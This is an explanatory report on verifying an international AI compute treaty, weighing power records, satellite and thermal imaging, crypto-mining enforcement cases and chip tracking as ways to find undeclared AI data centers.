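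Foreign inspectors would have far fewer visits, because the draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, and its executive council has to approve each by consensus. If 1,000 customers remained on the list and one of them was hiding a cluster, 20 random visits would have a 2% chance of finding it. The verifier would need other evidence to shorten the list before using any visits.

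### How many other customers look the same

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what a searcher would see at sites of three sizes. They allow about 1 kW for each H100-equivalent, so 10 MW would run about 10,000 H100s. With the model site's allowance for servers and cooling, the same power would run about 6,400.

| | 10 MW | 1 MW | 100 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents, by their rounding | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
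| Data centers of at least this size, worldwide | 335–1,325 | 1,325–30,000 | 10,000–30,000 |
| Other customers with a similar load | Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, cryptocurrency mines, large hospital and university campuses | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores, telephone exchanges | Millions of mid-size businesses in the US alone |
| Visible cooling equipment | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hotel | Ordinary air-conditioning units |
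| Can power records find it? | Partly | Partly | No |
| Can they find it if the owner is hiding it? | No | No | No |

They consider power records fully effective only at 100,000 H100-equivalents, and only partly effective at that size if the owner is hiding the site. A utility can easily see a 10 MW load, but it can't tell from the load alone that the customer is an AI data center.

Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match, because they are also buildings full of computers that run day and night. EIA has identified 137 in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. They average 75 MW, and the largest reach 500 MW. Mining machines can't train AI models, but an owner can replace them and keep the building and grid connection. ChinaTechNews.com's *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) reports that the mining companies CleanSpark and MARA are converting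 their grid connections for AI. A mine's meter readings might hardly change when the machines are replaced, so a single inspection couldn't rule it out permanently.

The data-center counts are rough estimates from Pilz and Heim. For sites above 100 MW, they added up what the big technology companies report and checked the result against the industry's total power consumption. Their ranges have only a 70% chance of containing the true number. They expect to have missed many smaller company-owned data centers and many in China, and the industry has grown since 2023. They give no figure for 1 MW, so the table's range for it is wide. They also cite reports that the US government uses several thousand data centers, mostly small. Some of those would be among the hardest for a foreign inspector to enter.

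Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into keeping known chips within the rules, keeping new chips from escaping control, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as treaty limits get lower. They think most sites remain detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents unless someone deliberately conceals them, in which case they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes 32,000 H100s, which is within that range.

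They acknowledge that little evidence supports these figures. The 10,000 figure comes from one piece of public research, and intelligence agencies may do better. The effect of concealment is especially uncertain. They also assess only what is technically possible, so legal or commercial obstacles could stop a search at larger sizes.

### Checking the list from above

The only research is a classifier by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centers in satellite images. In its test, it found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. With so few small sites, the test doesn't show exactly where detection begins to fail.

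A limit near 10 MW has a plausible physical explanation. Cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW, and they look out of place on a building as small as a 10 MW data center, which needs only about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A 1 MW data center can use the same kind of chiller as a supermarket, and a 100 kW data center fits in a 12-metre container.

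But this depends on the owner choosing conventional cooling, which Amazon didn't do at New Carlisle. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is more skeptical, describing ordinary satellite images as poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch because even very large ones may look like generic buildings. It also describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual. An automated search would have to be extremely accurate, since a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of a million industrial buildings would produce 10,000 false leads.

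Satellite images are much better at following construction at a known site than at finding an unknown one. In April 2025, the developer of a data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. Images from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Epoch AI can also estimate a site's size once it knows the location. Its *Google Omaha* puts that site at 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, however, Epoch AI expects some data centers to be too obscure to find and says the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute.

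Thermal images like those of xAI's turbines can also show whether a data hall is running. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50 MW data hall that was due to start in October 2025. The rooftop cooling units were installed but cold, so the company concluded that the hall wasn't running. A foreign verifier would need permission to fly a drone there, but could use satellite images without it. HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish details as small as 3.5 metres. That should be enough to pick out a large building's cooling equipment, though many factories are hot too.

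Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, conclude that thermal imaging is unlikely to detect a working underwater data center except in shallow, calm water. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 150 to 200 MW. This power would normally come from shore by cable, so it would still appear in a utility's records. Installation would also be conspicuous, because only about 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay suitable power cables. Teague and colleagues think a state would more likely put a secret data center underground or disguise it as a factory.

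Both of those alternatives use grid power unless the owner generates electricity on site, so power records are most useful for finding sites that images miss. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the two methods are independent, so using both narrows the list more than either alone. If each missed 30% of sites for unrelated reasons, both would miss only 9%. That figure is too optimistic for a determined state, which would choose a site that both methods would miss, such as a tunnel on a military base with its own power plant.

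### What illegal cryptocurrency mining tells a verifier

Governments have been searching for hidden cryptocurrency mining for years, because some miners steal electricity and others operate where mining is banned. The results of these searches are some of the best evidence on how a search for undeclared AI sites might go.

Utilities can find small cryptocurrency mines when the electricity is stolen. Новосибирские новости's *«Россети Новосибирск» добились условного срока для майнера-энерговора* (2026) reports on a man in Novosibirsk, Russia, who occupied a plot of land, put up a building for his machines and connected it to a transformer substation without a meter. He took 728,000 kWh in a year before the utility found him in 2025. That is an average of 83 kW, enough to run about 53 H100s with cooling. The authorities found nine such mines across the region that year, which together had stolen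 4 million kWh.

In a much larger campaign, Malaysian police and the national utility seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com. They seized an average of about 25 machines per raid, which would together draw roughly 75 kW if each drew 3 kW. The energy ministry links about $1.1 billion in losses over five years to some 14,000 illegal sites, so the raids may have reached only a fraction of them.

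These cases look more encouraging than Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate for 100 kW, but the miners were caught because they stole electricity. A government or company hiding an AI cluster could avoid this kind of detection by paying for its electricity.

China is a closer comparison, because its government banned mining itself in 2021. Cambridge University estimates where mining happens using location data from mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their computing power. South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* reports that China's share of mining went from virtually nothing in August 2021 to 22.3% in September. Nobody could build that many mines in a month, so many miners had probably kept their machines or had been hiding their location. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) attributes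 China's return as a major hub to covert operations.

Mining continued in China, which by the end of October 2025 again ranked third in the world with a 14% share of Bitcoin mining, according to Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025). The United States had about 38% of mining in January 2022, and the 137 mines that the EIA later identified there have a capacity of 10,275 MW. At the same ratio, China's share would need very roughly 4 GW. These figures come from different years and the true number could be half as large, but that would still be enough power for about 20 model sites.

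Local officials in China may have had little interest in looking for the mines, so China's experience doesn't prove that its utilities couldn't find them. In a Reuters story carried by LexisNexis, a miner in Xinjiang says that much of the region's energy can't be sent elsewhere, so a mine gives producers a customer for power they couldn't otherwise sell. A treaty would face the same problem if the officials responsible for the search benefited from undeclared sites. Some miners also avoid the grid. The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) says that mining in China "just moved off-grid" after the ban, and notes that public data doesn't show where in the country it takes place.

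Outsiders learned of China's hidden mines through the pools that miners have to connect to to earn money, not through electricity records. A secret training cluster has no such need to communicate with outsiders, so a comparable AI program might have left even less evidence. But while mining machines are easy to buy and work independently of each other, large AI clusters need scarce chips, fast networks and more technicians, which gives a verifier other ways to find them.

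### Whether to track the chips or the power

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips mainly because of distributed training, in which several data centers train one model together. A run that needs 100,000 H100s could be split across 20 sites with 5,000 each. Each site would draw 6 MW, which is too little to detect in power records, according to the paper. A state could easily afford to split the run even if doing so raised its cost by 30%.

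Companies already train models across several data centers, as Google did for Gemini using its own fast network. It is less clear whether sites with ordinary connections can do the same. In their July 2026 paper, Koopmanschap and Barten list training over slow connections as one of the trends that will make treaty limits harder to enforce.

By a rough calculation, the connection between sites probably wouldn't prevent a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. That is enough to train a model with 90 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 1.8 trillion tokens. The run would take about 320 H100s 90 days, and the chips could be divided among 13 sites of 25. Each site would draw only 39 kW and have enough memory for a full copy of the model. At 16 bits per parameter, an update to the whole model is 180 gigabytes. If the sites exchanged updates once an hour, each would have to send 0.4 gigabits per second, which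 a business fiber connection can carry.

A model might not learn as well with such infrequent updates, but if the run needed 30% more computing, four more sites would supply it. For a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the argument against relying on power is therefore even stronger than the paper's 6 MW example suggests.

Splitting a run also gives the verifier more chances to catch the cheater, though, so it helps the cheater only if the smaller sites are much harder to find. If each of the 20 sites had a 10% chance of discovery, independent of the others, the verifier would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. At 2% per site, the chance would be 33%.

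Each site also needs staff. Teague and colleagues cite the training of Meta's Llama 3, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, a site with 5,000 chips would have one about every ten hours, and some repairs need a technician on site. Staff at 20 sites would know that something unusual was happening. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programs and the tracking of who holds each chip to remain effective even when a party splits its compute into small clusters.

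Better chips also make power a weaker signal. If energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, the computing that takes 6 MW now would take about 1.1 MW in five years. Smuggling would get easier too. If each year's chips are 1.6 times as fast as the previous year's, fewer than 500 could replace the 5,000 H100s after five years. Chip tracking still has an advantage, because a serial number is as informative for one chip as for a thousand, while a power reading becomes harder to interpret as the hidden load shrinks.

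The paper also objects that most data centers contain no AI chips, so inspecting all of them would intrude on a great deal of unrelated work, including work on classified government networks. It cites a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data-center electricity went to non-AI uses. By 2025, AI-focused sites used 32% of that electricity, so the objection is now somewhat weaker, though not for the classified networks.

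The best argument for tracking chips is that few companies can make them. The paper counts fewer than 20 relevant factories. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. They think tracking is enough to control new chips, at least for now. In the worst case, governments could stop production.

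Chip tracking is weakest for chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Another 1.1 million are in China, and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025.

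Power records could help find these chips even though they are missing from sales records. A million H100s in use would draw about 1.6 GW. Even if their owners spread them over 200 sites, each site would draw nearly 8 MW, enough to stand out on a utility's list. Many smuggled chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centers whose owners hid the purchase but not the electricity use. If the authorities listed every data center above 1 MW and counted the chips inside, they could find a large share of the missing chips without having to tell from meter readings which sites run AI.

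Searching electricity records for undeclared sites would work only with the host government's help. If the state itself had hidden the chips, a foreign verifier would have to rely on satellite images, informants, its 20 inspections and the sales records of chip makers in other countries.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends monitoring data-center construction as well as chips. It would make sense to rely mainly on chip records and search the power records most intensively when the treaty takes effect. If no new chips left the factories unrecorded after that, the hidden stock could only shrink. AI chips usually last about five years, so most of today's missing chips would be worn out or obsolete by the early 2030s.
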